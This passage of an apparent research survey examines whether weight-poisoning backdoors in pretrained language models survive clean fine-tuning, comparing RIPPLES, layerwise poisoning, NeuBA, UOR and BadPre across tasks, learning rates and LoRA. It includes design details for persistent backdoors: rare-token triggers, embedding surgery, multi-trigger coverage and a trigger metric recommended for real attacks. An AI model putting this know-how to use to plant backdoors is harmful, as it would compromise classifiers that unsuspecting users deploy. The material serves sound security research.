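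Take a model with only two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and a backdoor gradient of (2, 1). Suppose the backdoor loss is 0.10, so the model gives the target class a probability of about 90% on a triggered input. The user's gradient then determines what happens:

| User's gradient | Inner product | Change in backdoor loss | Target-class probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 1) | −5 | +0.05 | 86% |
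| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| (3, −1) | 5 | −0.05 | 95% |

A user whose gradient is (−3, 1) weakens the backdoor without knowing it exists, while a gradient of (3, −1) strengthens it. RIPPLe penalises only negative inner products, so at its usual strength of 0.1 it would add 0.5 to the attacker's loss for (−3, 1) and nothing for the other two gradients.

The approximation covers one small step of plain gradient descent. A default run on SST-2 takes about 6,300 steps, and both gradients change during the run. Adam, the user's optimiser in these experiments, also rescales the step for each weight, so the approximation describes its updates only roughly. RIPPLe applies its penalty at the weights the attacker releases, so it directly protects the backdoor only at the start of the user's training.

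In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use the same expansion to study backdoors in coding agents. They separate a backdoor's strength, meaning how low its loss is before fine-tuning, from its gradient compatibility, which is the inner product divided by the length of the backdoor gradient. They made variants of one backdoored model and fine-tuned each on clean data. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors still succeeded on 23% of triggered inputs after fine-tuning, and the strongest on up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, success generally rose with compatibility but sometimes fell.

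Strength probably helps a backdoor survive because a model that is almost certain of the attacker's output can lose a lot of confidence before it gives a different one. Zhan and colleagues could only hold each factor roughly constant, and they warn that the approximation doesn't predict a whole training run. But their results support the idea that a backdoor's survival depends on more than the direction of the user's first step.

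### Why rare triggers survive

BERT stores a separate embedding for each token in its vocabulary. If "cf" doesn't occur in a batch of training text, its embedding doesn't affect the user's loss for that batch, so the embedding's gradient is zero. A common trigger such as "the" would get a non-zero gradient in almost every batch.

Li and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can remove a backdoor even when the trigger's embedding stays the same, by changing the layers above it. Those layers turn the embedding into a label, and every training sentence changes them.

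Fine-tuning on a clean dataset that never contains the trigger "cf" is a mild test of backdoor persistence, because no example penalises the model for responding to the trigger. Any erasure is a side effect of learning something else. A stricter test would add the trigger to some training sentences and keep their correct labels. A user who had discovered the trigger could do the same to try to remove the backdoor.

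Some users' fine-tuning data would meet the conditions of the stricter test by chance. A shopping site's data, for example, might include angry reviews of Nvidia products, correctly labelled negative, which would train the model against an "Nvidia means positive" backdoor. The 100% flip rate for company names probably comes from the mild version of the test, because SST-2 consists of film reviews, which are unlikely to mention those companies. Natural occurrences of a trigger can also help the attacker. If "mb" appears in legitimate Enron mail, those messages are labelled "not spam", which is the label the attacker wants.

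### Learning rate and batch size

Kurita and colleagues changed the user's settings one at a time for RIPPLES on SST-2, under full data knowledge. They then combined the higher learning rate with smaller batches. The results, in percent, were:

| User's setting | Label flip rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default: Adam, learning rate 0.00002, batches of 32 | 100 | 92.3 |
| Weight decay of 0.00001 | 100 | 91.3 |
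| Plain gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam | 100 | 91.4 |
| Batches of 8 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 65.0 | 90.1 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 and batches of 8 | 63.1 | 90.7 |

They conclude that a higher learning rate and smaller batches both weaken the backdoor, but these numbers support only the claim about the learning rate. At the default learning rate, using batches of 8 stopped the backdoor from working on about one of the 428 sentences. At the higher rate, it did so for another eight, which is within sampling error.

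The small effect of batch size is surprising. Cutting the batch size to a quarter quadruples the number of updates. If damage accumulated as in the first-order formula, this should have weakened the backdoor more than a learning rate 2.5 times higher, but it weakened it far less. The size of each update may matter more than the total, because the terms the formula leaves out grow with the square of the learning rate. This is only a guess, since each setting was run only once.

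The SGD result is weaker evidence of persistence than it looks. Adam moves most weights by an amount close to the learning rate, whereas SGD multiplies the learning rate by the gradient, which usually makes the step much smaller. If Kurita and colleagues kept the rate at 0.00002, SGD would hardly have changed the model. The accuracy of 91.4% doesn't rule this out, since the attacker had already trained the model on SST-2.

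A mismatch between the user's and the attacker's learning rates doesn't seem to explain why the backdoor faded. Kurita and colleagues checked this by poisoning at the higher rate too. With SST-2, Yelp and Amazon as the attacker's data, the flip rates stayed within about three points of the earlier ones, and clean accuracy fell by two to three points.

When the user used both the higher learning rate and batches of 8, the three methods produced these flip rates, in percent:

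| User's data | Attacker's data | Clean model | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 6.3 | 39.5 | 50.5 | 63.1 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 6.3 | 10.3 | 29.6 | 52.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 6.3 | 25.5 | 14.3 | 50.0 |
| SST-2 | Amazon | 6.3 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 55.8 |
| OffensEval | OffensEval | 13.9 | 56.7 | 64.2 | 100 |
| OffensEval | Jigsaw | 13.9 | 57.1 | 65.0 | 81.7 |
| OffensEval | Twitter | 13.9 | 49.6 | 66.7 | 91.3 |

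On OffensEval, with Jigsaw as the proxy, RIPPLES fell by 15 points, from 96.7% at the default settings to 81.7%. This drop understates how much of the backdoor was erased, because the clean model's rate rose from 7.3% to 13.9%. RIPPLES's lead over the clean model fell by 21.6 points.

Backdoors survived better on OffensEval than on SST-2. One likely reason is that SST-2 has about five times as many training texts, so three passes over it involve about five times as many updates. OffensEval tweets also received three triggers each instead of one.

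### Which part of RIPPLES resists fine-tuning

RIPPLe's penalty alone did little to preserve the backdoor on SST-2 when the attacker had only Yelp or Amazon reviews. Its flip rate was below BadNet's in both cases, and with Amazon it was only four points above the clean model's. Some of BadNet's flips were probably ordinary errors, since its accuracy fell to 87.0% with Yelp and 82.3% with Amazon. Still, a penalty based on another dataset's gradient at the starting weights protected the backdoor poorly over about 25,000 updates.

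Kurita and colleagues also tested the other part of RIPPLES, the replacement of the trigger's embedding, which they call embedding surgery. At the higher learning rate with batches of 8, they obtained these flip rates on SST-2, in percent:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery only | 38.6 | 30.1 | 32.0 | 32.7 |
| BadNet with surgery | 50.7 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 57.2 |
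| RIPPLe, then surgery | 34.9 | 25.7 | 38.0 | 35.3 |
| Surgery, then RIPPLe (RIPPLES) | 63.1 | 52.8 | 50.0 | 55.8 |

Embedding surgery alone flipped about a third of the negative sentences without any training on triggered examples. It makes the trigger "cf" work somewhat like a word of praise, and fine-tuning leaves the new embedding in place. The order of surgery and RIPPLe matters, probably because doing surgery second discards the embedding that the rest of the poisoned model has learned to respond to. Kurita and colleagues conclude that surgery and RIPPLe's penalty complement each other. That fits three of the four columns, but in the Amazon reviews column, BadNet with surgery did as well as RIPPLES.

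### The 50% floor and XLNet

Kurita and colleagues write that RIPPLES keeps a flip rate of at least 50% "in all cases". This is true of their BERT results, where the lowest figure is exactly 50.0%. Their appendix repeats the SST-2 test on XLNet with the same learning rate and batch size, and there the claim fails:

| Attacker's data | Clean model (%) | BadNet (%) | RIPPLe (%) | RIPPLES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
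| SST-2 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.1 | 40.2 |
| IMDb | 12.9 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 28.3 |
| Yelp | 12.9 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 36.4 |
| Amazon | 12.9 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 30.1 |

RIPPLES still had a clear effect, with flip rates 15 to 27 points above the clean model's. The BadNet and RIPPLe rates were indistinguishable from the clean rate on 428 sentences, so there is no sign that those backdoors survived, although most of them had flipped more than 94% of the sentences at the default settings.

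These settings worked poorly for XLNet, though. The clean XLNet model's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 85.4%, so a user who tried several learning rates would have chosen a different one. The clean BERT model's accuracy fell only two points, from 92.9% to 90.9%, which a user might accept.

Kurita and colleagues suggest that a learning rate just below the point where training diverges could be an effective countermeasure. This would have helped on SST-2, but on OffensEval RIPPLES still flipped the classification of every tweet under full data knowledge. They couldn't test this on Enron because training diverged at any rate above the default. A higher learning rate seems to be a partial defence that sometimes reduces accuracy more than the user can accept.

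### Poisoning the early layers

Li and colleagues aimed their 2021 attack at the same weakness. Ordinary poisoning calculates the attacker's loss from the model's last layer, so they expected the backdoor to form mostly in the upper layers, which fine-tuning also changes most. Their layerwise method passes the summary vector from every BERT layer through a shared classifier and adds up the losses, to train the early layers to recognise the trigger themselves.

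The attacker trained for five passes at a learning rate of 0.00002. The user trained for three passes with batches of 32, at 0.0001 for sentiment and 0.00005 for spam. The sentiment rate is twice the top of the range that Li and colleagues consider normal for BERT. They inserted one trigger per text, and also tested a version in which only a pair of tokens, such as "cf" and "bb", activates the backdoor. Their flip rates, in percent, were:

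| User's data | Attacker's data | Clean model | BadNet | RIPPLe | Layerwise | Layerwise, token pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 54.5 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 8.9 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 13.8 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 8.6 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 | 39.0 |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 0.7 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| Lingspam | Enron | 0.7 | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 | 92.0 |
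| Enron | Lingspam | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 32.2 |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 | 72.4 |

With a single-token trigger, the layerwise attack beat both older methods by about 15 to 39 points in five of the eight settings and gained little or nothing in the other three. Token pairs did slightly worse than single tokens on sentiment but much better on spam, which surprised Li and colleagues. They suspect that the backdoor is harder to erase when the model has to learn the connection between two tokens. A pair also puts twice as many trigger tokens into each email, which could explain part of the gain.

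They also varied the learning rate on SST-2. All the methods worked at 0.00002, but BadNet and RIPPLe fell below 50% by 0.00007, while the layerwise backdoor held up better. To see where it survived, they used each layer's summary vector to classify sentences after fine-tuning. The early layers still responded to the trigger, and the response weakened only in the last few. This is good evidence for their explanation, at least on SST-2.

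Li and colleagues left a large gap in their comparison by running RIPPLe without embedding surgery. They say including it would be unfair because surgery changes the embeddings of popular words, but Kurita and colleagues replace only the trigger's embedding. Surgery accounted for much of RIPPLES's resistance to a higher learning rate, so it isn't clear that the layerwise attack is better than RIPPLES, the best 2020 method. Comparing the two sets of published figures wouldn't resolve this, since the teams used different learning rates, batch sizes and target classes.

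The layerwise attack also lowered accuracy. With full data knowledge, the single-token version scored 89.5% on SST-2, compared with 92.5% for the clean model, and 88.6% on IMDb, compared with 93.5%. Both drops exceed the two points that Kurita and colleagues allowed when tuning.

### Training only a few weights

Many users now avoid updating the whole model because it takes so much computation. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) compared full fine-tuning with four methods that need less computation. LoRA trains small matrices whose product is added to the original weights. Prompt tuning and two versions of P-tuning train vectors that act as extra prompt text.

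Every backdoor in the comparison succeeded more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, for the rare-word BadNet attack after the user trained on clean SST-2 data:

| Model | Attacker's data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 | 45.8 | 98.4 | 95.6 | 98.2 | 96.4 |
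| BERT | IMDb | 77.6 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 44.7 | 100 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 76.4 |
| RoBERTa | IMDb | 13.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 | 43.8 |
| LLaMA | SST-2 | 36.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | not reported |
| LLaMA | IMDb | 33.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | not reported |

Full fine-tuning removed much of the backdoor in every row, while LoRA removed almost none. The exception among the parameter-efficient methods is P-tuning v2 on RoBERTa. Zhao and colleagues attribute its lower attack success rates to its larger number of trainable weights. This explanation fits the first-order formula, in which only the weights that the user trains contribute to the change in the backdoor loss.

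The parameter-efficient methods performed about as well as full fine-tuning on the user's task. In the first row, their clean accuracies ranged from 92.6% to 93.3%, compared with 92.9% for full fine-tuning, so a user would have no reason to suspect that one classifier was much less safe than another. Zhao and colleagues used different learning rates for different methods, from 0.00002 to 0.002. Parameter-efficient methods usually need the higher rates, so learning rates that were too low are unlikely to explain these methods' results.

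Full fine-tuning doesn't reliably protect against backdoors. BadNet's attack success rate was still 98.6% on SST-2 with Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, and at least 99.6% on product reviews with LLaMA. With LLaMA and a sentence trigger on SST-2, the rate was 99.7% when the attacker had the user's data but 14.2% when the attacker had IMDb. Having the user's data doesn't always help the attacker, as the two BERT rows show.

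BadNet's attack success rate also stayed above 99% after full fine-tuning on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not, but this may have nothing to do with persistence. Zhao and colleagues made label 0 the attacker's target, which means "unacceptable" in CoLA's standard release. Inserting "mn" into a grammatical sentence makes it ungrammatical, so even a clean classifier should put it in the target class. Consistent with this explanation, grammatical paraphrases used as triggers gave much lower rates with SST-2 as the proxy, 24% on BERT and 30% on RoBERTa after full fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues report no attack success rate for clean models, so their results don't show how much of BadNet's rate comes from the backdoor.

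### Why LoRA leaves the backdoor in place

The usual explanation for LoRA's weakness is that its updates have low rank, meaning that they can change the model in only a few independent directions. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* argues that the main problems are the size and direction of the updates. For a single linear classifier, it gives a threshold for how much the user must scale up the LoRA update before the correct label wins on a triggered input:

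s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

The ratio σ_pre/σ_Δ compares the largest effect the original weights can have on an input with the largest effect the update can have. ρ_bd measures how strongly the trigger pushes towards the attacker's label, and ρ_eff measures how far the update's support for the correct label exceeds its own sensitivity to the trigger. When σ_pre/σ_Δ = 20, ρ_bd = 0.5 and ρ_eff = 0.25, the scaling factor has to exceed 40.

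This result assumes only a minimum for the backdoor's strength, but the conclusion requires a maximum, so the threshold holds only if ρ_bd is the backdoor's exact strength. Real models also have many layers, so the formula is better as an explanation than as a way to calculate a safe setting.

Measurements on BERT and RoBERTa models support the explanation. In every layer, the largest effect of the LoRA update was far smaller than that of the original weights. The poisoned models could often do the user's task before any fine-tuning. A BERT model poisoned on IMDb classified 75.8% of SST-2 correctly, and one poisoned on film reviews scored 86.2% on product reviews. Such a model needs only small adjustments, which leave most of the backdoor intact.

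LoRA's weakness applies to backdoors that are already in the weights. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) studied poison in the user's own training data and found that LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning, by up to 30% on some datasets, including SST-2. Both results make sense if LoRA changes the model less, which would make it worse at removing an old backdoor and slower to learn a new one.

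### Final rate, ratio or curve

Zhan and colleagues measure persistence by the attack success rate after the user's training. This final rate is what matters to the user, since it describes the classifier they will deploy. It doesn't show how much of the backdoor the training removed, so it is tempting to divide it by the rate before fine-tuning. These invented numbers show what can go wrong when the clean model's flip rate is 10%:

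| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Final ÷ initial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong backdoor | 100% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Weak backdoor | 20% | 18% | 0.90 |
| No backdoor | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |

The ratio ranks these models in the wrong order. The strong backdoor has the lowest score even though it still flips most inputs, and the model with no backdoor has a perfect score. Subtracting the clean rate first gives 0.56 for the strong backdoor and 0.80 for the weak one, which is still the wrong order. For the model with no backdoor, the corrected ratio is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

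The initial success rate can also hide differences in strength. Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoor in a seven-billion-parameter model already succeeded on all 100 test inputs before fine-tuning. They then strengthened it until its loss was about 30 times lower. The success rate couldn't rise above 100%, so dividing by the initial rate would make the two backdoors look equally strong at the start.

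The initial rate is sometimes close to zero for reasons unrelated to the backdoor's strength. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), attack success was low after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test. It rose after clean fine-tuning taught the model that format, so the ratio could be far above one. If the attacker releases a model with no classifier attached, there is no initial flip rate to divide by.

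Plotting attack success over the course of training avoids the division and gives more information. Two backdoors might both end at 40% attack success, but one may have levelled off early while the other was still falling by ten points per pass over the data. The user could probably remove more of the second by training longer. Zhan and colleagues plotted such curves and found that attack success rose and fell during clean fine-tuning, so a single measurement can catch a temporary high or low. Further clean training on the same data reduced the remaining attack success but didn't eliminate it.

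Li and colleagues' learning-rate curve compares separate completed runs rather than stages of a single run. Both kinds of curve are useful as long as they also show the clean model's flip rate and the poisoned model's accuracy at each point. Without the accuracy, a reader can't tell whether the training that removed a backdoor left the model accurate enough for a user to accept. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) extends the timeline beyond a single task, with clean SST-2 training followed by training on programming and arithmetic.

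## From two labels to harder tasks

Suppose an attack flips every negative sentence in SST-2. To conclude that it would also work on news topics, question answering or translation, one has to assume four things:

1. If the trigger makes the model wrong, the model gives the answer the attacker wants.
2. The attacker knows which answer to aim for when poisoning the weights.
3. The trigger still affects the model after the user trains it for a different task.
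4. Controlling one internal vector is enough to control the whole output.

### Wrong answers and chosen answers

A negative review has only one wrong label, so any error on it is a success for an attacker who wants "positive". On a five-point scale, a very negative review has four wrong labels, and the attacker wants only one of them. Let e be the share of non-target inputs that the model misclassifies once the trigger is present, and k the number of labels. If the errors spread evenly over the wrong labels, then:

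label flip rate = e / (k − 1)

A trigger that makes the model wrong on 80% of these inputs has a flip rate of 80% with two labels but only 20% with five.

A classifier's errors don't spread evenly across the wrong labels. In *UOR*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a clean BERT on SST-5, the five-label version of the film-review data, and it reached 51% accuracy. When they inserted triggers, the model assigned about 36% of the inputs from other classes to one label, compared with the roughly 12% expected if errors were spread evenly. How hard an attack is therefore depends on which label the attacker wants as well as on the number of labels.

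Their results on Swag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, also show a gap between wrong answers and the attacker's chosen answers. Their best attack made the model answer wrongly 66.1% of the time but pick the attacker's option only 33.9% of the time. The clean model's rates were 37.9% and 6.7%, respectively.

Extra labels help an attacker who only wants to cause errors. If a trigger forces the same label on every input and the classes are equally common, the classifier mislabels half of the inputs when there are two labels and four fifths when there are five.

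Backdoors can work reliably on five-label classifiers when the attacker can train directly for the target label. In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) poisoned the training data of five-label sentiment classifiers and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier predicted the target label, which is "strong positive" in their printed examples. Adding invisible control characters to the end of a text succeeded 100% of the time on SST-5 and 99.3% on Amazon reviews. Replacing a word with a rare synonym succeeded 90.0% and 93.3% of the time, respectively. The SST-5 backdoors were far more reliable than the classifiers, which labeled only about 55% of clean sentences correctly. The study didn't test fine-tuning on clean data afterwards, so its results don't show whether such backdoors would survive it.

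### A trigger tied to a vector

An attacker who targets the label "positive" can't use that target if the user builds a news classifier, which has no such label. Two 2021 attacks avoid this problem by tying each trigger to an internal vector instead. The user adds a new layer that converts BERT's summary vector into a label. If the trigger always produces the same vector, the new layer will always give the same label, regardless of the rest of the text.

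Zhang and colleagues' NeuBA attack works this way. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) describe another such attack in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*. They start with two copies of BERT and freeze one. On clean text, they train the other copy to match the frozen one. On text with a trigger, they train its summary vector towards a fixed target and keep its other outputs close to the frozen copy's. The attacker needs only general text, such as Wikipedia articles.

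The attacker can't tell in advance which label the user's new layer will assign to the vector. If every label is equally likely and the attacker wants "very positive", a single trigger has a 50% chance of producing that label when there are two labels and a 20% chance when there are five. If it produces another label, its flip rate for the target is zero, even though it controls every answer.

Planting several triggers with different vectors improves the odds. If m triggers land independently, the chance that at least one reaches the target is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^m:

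| Triggers | Two labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 49% |
| 6 | 98% | 74% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 87% |

Zhang and colleagues planted six triggers and tested only two-label tasks, cutting a traffic-sign dataset down to two signs. They write that the attack would perform equally well with more labels, because the link between a trigger and its class doesn't depend on the number of classes. That is a good argument that the trigger would control the answer, but it doesn't show that at least one trigger would produce the label the attacker wants. They acknowledge that NeuBA can't easily handle tasks with more classes than triggers.

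Coverage was imperfect even with two labels. The label a trigger produced depended on the random seed used in the user's fine-tuning. For "negative" on SST-2, the mean success rate over five seeds was 93.0%, with a standard deviation of 13.7. These figures are consistent with four runs near 100% and one near 66%.

The attacker also has to query the finished classifier to learn what each trigger does. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), a paper on defences, includes this step in its tests of NeuBA, where the attacker tries the planted triggers until one produces the target label. Those tests used SST-2 and IMDb, so they add no evidence about larger label sets.

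### How many labels the triggers reach

Shen, Ji and colleagues tested larger label sets. They fine-tuned on clean data and measured coverage, the share of labels that at least one trigger produced, averaged over ten repetitions. They compared two ways of choosing the vectors. In the "gradual" design, the vectors change step by step from all −1 to all +1. In the "corner" design, each vector has three blocks, each all −1 or all +1, which gives eight combinations. The table compares their results with the coverage that the formula above predicts if triggers land on labels at random.

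| Dataset | Labels | Gradual, 9 triggers | Random, 9 triggers | Corner, 8 triggers | Random, 8 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 75% | 92% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 65% | 67.8% | 61% |

The corner design does about as well as it would if triggers landed on labels at random. The gradual design does much worse, probably because neighbouring vectors often land on the same label. Doubling the number of triggers raised the corner design's coverage on YouTube to 82%, close to the 85% that the formula predicts. More triggers therefore help, but they may still miss a few labels.

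Du and colleagues tried to cover more labels by learning the vectors during training, pushing those of different triggers apart. They also searched for trigger words that suit the model. The table gives results for this version of UOR and for the corner design after clean fine-tuning. "Control" is how reliably a trigger produces the label it maps to. "Reach" averages the best trigger's reliability for each label across all labels, counting zero for any label that no trigger produces.

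| Dataset | Labels | Triggers | Corner: control | Corner: reach | UOR: control | UOR: reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 6 | 98.5% | 75.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| SST-5 | 5 | 6 | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Yelp | 5 | 6 | 97.2% | 36.7% | 92.3% | 77.8% |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 15 | 36.7% | 24.1% | 93.9% | 75.8% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 15 | 65.8% | 33.9% | 89.9% | 74.7% |

On SST-5, the corner design controlled every triggered input but reached only three of the five labels. A high success rate for a trigger's own label would not show that two labels were never reached.

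The comparison favours UOR because Du and colleagues ran the rival attacks themselves. Their version of NeuBA reached only 7.0% on SST-2, close to the clean model's 4.9%, while its inventors report 93% to 100%. The low scores that Du and colleagues give NeuBA on larger label sets may therefore reflect a weak reproduction and be poor evidence about the effect of the number of labels. Choosing the best trigger also raises the published scores. When Shen, Ji and colleagues tested the NeuBA model released by its inventors, its six triggers succeeded 31.0% of the time on average, and the best one 98.7%.

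Du and colleagues say they averaged five runs. However, they also report the share of labels attacked with at least 90% success, and every share corresponds to a whole number of labels. That would be unlikely if the shares were averages of five runs, so they may come from single runs, and a difference of one label could be chance.

### The same backdoor on another task

To compare attacks on texts of different lengths, Shen, Ji and colleagues count how many insertions a flip needs. For a text that the model doesn't already put in the trigger's label:

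- E is the smallest number of insertions that moves the text to that label.
- S = E × (trigger length) / (text length), measured in characters, is the share of the text that the triggers take up.
- C = 1/(E × S) combines the two, so a higher value means a better trigger.

If "cf" has to appear three times in a 120-character review, E is 3, S is 3 × 2/120 = 5%, and C is 6.7. They recommend triggers with a C above 10 for real attacks.

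They used E and S to compare their attack with RIPPLES, which they poisoned on SST-2 alone. After fine-tuning on each dataset, the averages were:

| User's data | RIPPLES: E | RIPPLES: S | Vector attack: E | Vector attack: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 2.6% | 1.00 | 2.5% |
| IMDb | 4.03 | 1.2% | 1.53 | 0.5% |
| OffensEval | 1.95 | 5.9% | 1.00 | 2.8% |
| Twitter | 6.27 | 17.1% | 1.14 | 3.4% |
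| Enron | 9.30 | 7.0% | 5.02 | 4.8% |

The two attacks look identical on SST-2, but RIPPLES needs about six triggers per tweet on Twitter. The tweets are only about 60% longer than the SST-2 sentences, so length can't explain most of the difference. A perfect sentiment result was therefore a poor predictor of the result on another two-label task.

E is undefined for a text that never flips. Enough nonsense words might flip a clean model too, and the comparison gives no values for one, so part of the effect at nine insertions may not come from the backdoor. E also measures movement towards whichever label the trigger ended up with, so it doesn't show that the attacker can choose the label.

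Du and colleagues also planted label-based backdoors on SST-2 and moved them to other tasks. RIPPLES succeeded on 40.1% of IMDb reviews, 27.7% of Enron emails and 17.3% of Twitter posts. The layerwise attack, with a pair of trigger tokens, succeeded on 98.3%, 98.3% and 95.2% of the same three datasets. So a backdoor trained on sentiment can transfer to spam or toxicity, but how well it transfers depends heavily on the attack.

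The low rates are ambiguous because the target was always label 0. Label 0 means the same thing on IMDb as on SST-2, but on Enron the user's new layer might attach the trigger to the other label. A low rate on Enron could therefore mean either that fine-tuning weakened the backdoor or that the trigger now pushes inputs toward the other label. Measuring the rates for both labels would show which happened.

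The amount of clean training matters too. Shen, Ji and colleagues normally fine-tuned on 8,000 examples. When they used more Amazon reviews, most triggers began to weaken at 128,000 examples, and the attack no longer worked at 512,000. They argue that most users have too little data to remove the backdoor. But Du and colleagues list 585,000 training examples for Yelp, and the gradual and corner designs still worked on at least 97% of triggered inputs there, so the number of examples alone evidently doesn't decide whether a backdoor survives.

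Fine-tuning also weakened trigger words that were relevant to the user's task. On Amazon reviews, "great" needed 8.4 insertions and "bad" 14.8, but "the" needed only 1.7 despite appearing about 40,000 times in the training data. An attacker who doesn't know the task can't know which meaningful words to avoid, which is another reason to prefer neutral or nonsense triggers.

### Sentence pairs, entities and answers

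Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BadPre*, tested the widest range of tasks with clean fine-tuning. They extend BERT's pretraining so that it fills in hidden words at random when a trigger is present, which damages its representation of the text. They don't aim for a particular answer and measure success by how far the score falls. These are some of their scores on triggered text, with the trigger in the first part when an input has two:

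| Task | Output | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 2 labels | 92.2 | 51.3 |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 2 labels | 90.1 | 50.5 |
| MRPC, whether two sentences are paraphrases | 2 labels | 81.4 | 31.6 |
| MNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 3 labels | 83.9 | 33.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0, question answering (F1) | A passage of text, or no answer | 75.0 | 60.9 |
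| CoNLL-2003, named entities | A tag for each word | 88.0 | 40.9 |

The damage carries over to many tasks, and in sentence pairs the trigger works in either sentence. But a lower score doesn't show which answers the model gave. An accuracy of about 51% on SST-2 could mean random answers, or "positive" every time. On MRPC, F1 fell to zero, so the model never correctly recognised a paraphrase. Its accuracy of 31.6% is what it would get by answering "not a paraphrase" every time. Whether that would be a complete success or a complete failure depends on which answer the attacker wanted.

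The question-answering result is harder to interpret because about half of the SQuAD 2.0 development questions have no answer in the passage, so a model that always declined to answer would score about 50. The trigger makes the model worse, but the scores don't show that an attacker could make it give a particular false answer.

Named-entity recognition, in which the model tags each word as part of a person's name, a place and so on, has the same gap. In Shen, Ji and colleagues' experiment, the trigger "cf" cut accuracy on named entities from 98.5% to 0%, mostly because the model tagged them as ordinary words. An attacker could use this to hide a name from an automated search, but not to make the model tag a person as a company. Du and colleagues tried to choose the tag for the trigger word itself. Their six triggers produced three of the nine tag classes, and they call reliable targeted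 attacks on such tasks an open challenge.

### When the output is a sentence

Translation has no fixed list of labels, so the evaluator has to decide which outputs count as a success. In *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023) use several rules to judge success in translation and summarisation. They poisoned 0.2% of the training data, using the name "Brunson" as the trigger.

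A keyword attack succeeds when the output contains the attacker's word. In English-to-German translation, this happened for 96.7% of the triggered test sentences and 93.8% of real tweets containing the name, while ordinary translation quality barely fell. The first figure is based on a small sample, because the standard test set had only 91 suitable sentences.

A sentence attack succeeds if the output contains the attacker's whole sentence, even with other words around it. The best version succeeded 99.5% of the time when the trigger came first in the input, 28.5% when it came last and 53.3% on tweets. Trigger position matters a great deal here, whereas Kurita and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on SST-2.

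Another attack makes the model stop translating when it reaches the trigger. The attack counts as successful only if the output ends exactly at the trigger's position. An output that ends one word later counts as a failure, although the reader loses nearly as much of the translation. A success rate for generated text is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how success was defined.

When a model generates text, even a modest attack success rate can be strong evidence of a backdoor, because a clean translator will almost never produce the attacker's sentence by mistake. Nearly all of the 28.5% is due to the backdoor, whereas the same rate on SST-2 would include several points of ordinary error.

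For weight poisoning, the missing evidence concerns what happens after clean fine-tuning:

| Attack | Outputs tested | Does the user fine-tune on clean data afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 2 labels | Yes |
| Vector attack by Shen, Ji and colleagues | Up to 9 labels, entity tags | Yes |
| BadPre | Up to 3 labels, entity tags, answers | Yes |
| UOR | Up to 14 labels, entity tags, multiple choice | Yes |
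| BadNL | Up to 5 labels, translation | No |
| Attacks by Chen, Cheng and Huang | Translation, summaries | No |

Chen, Cheng and Huang do fine-tune some models, but on poisoned data after clean training, which reverses the order used in weight poisoning. None of the six studies shows an attacker choosing what a model writes once a user has fine-tuned it on clean data. Work from 2025 and 2026 on mathematics, code and agents has begun to fill this gap.

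### The case for two-label tests

Two-label tests take so little compute that researchers can repeat them with many seeds and learning rates, which a study of persistence needs most. Researchers have used the same datasets since 2020, so they can compare a new attack with earlier ones. Scoring needs no human judge and no rule about which outputs are close enough to count as a match.

Two-label tests are also sensitive. If a trigger still disrupts the model's predictions after fine-tuning but no longer produces the attacker's chosen label, a two-label test will often record the disruption as flips, while a ten-label test that counts only the target label might miss it. This sensitivity also makes a failed attack informative. If a trigger flips hardly any inputs in either direction, it has little effect on that classifier, and an attacker has little reason to expect it to produce one chosen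 label out of ten.

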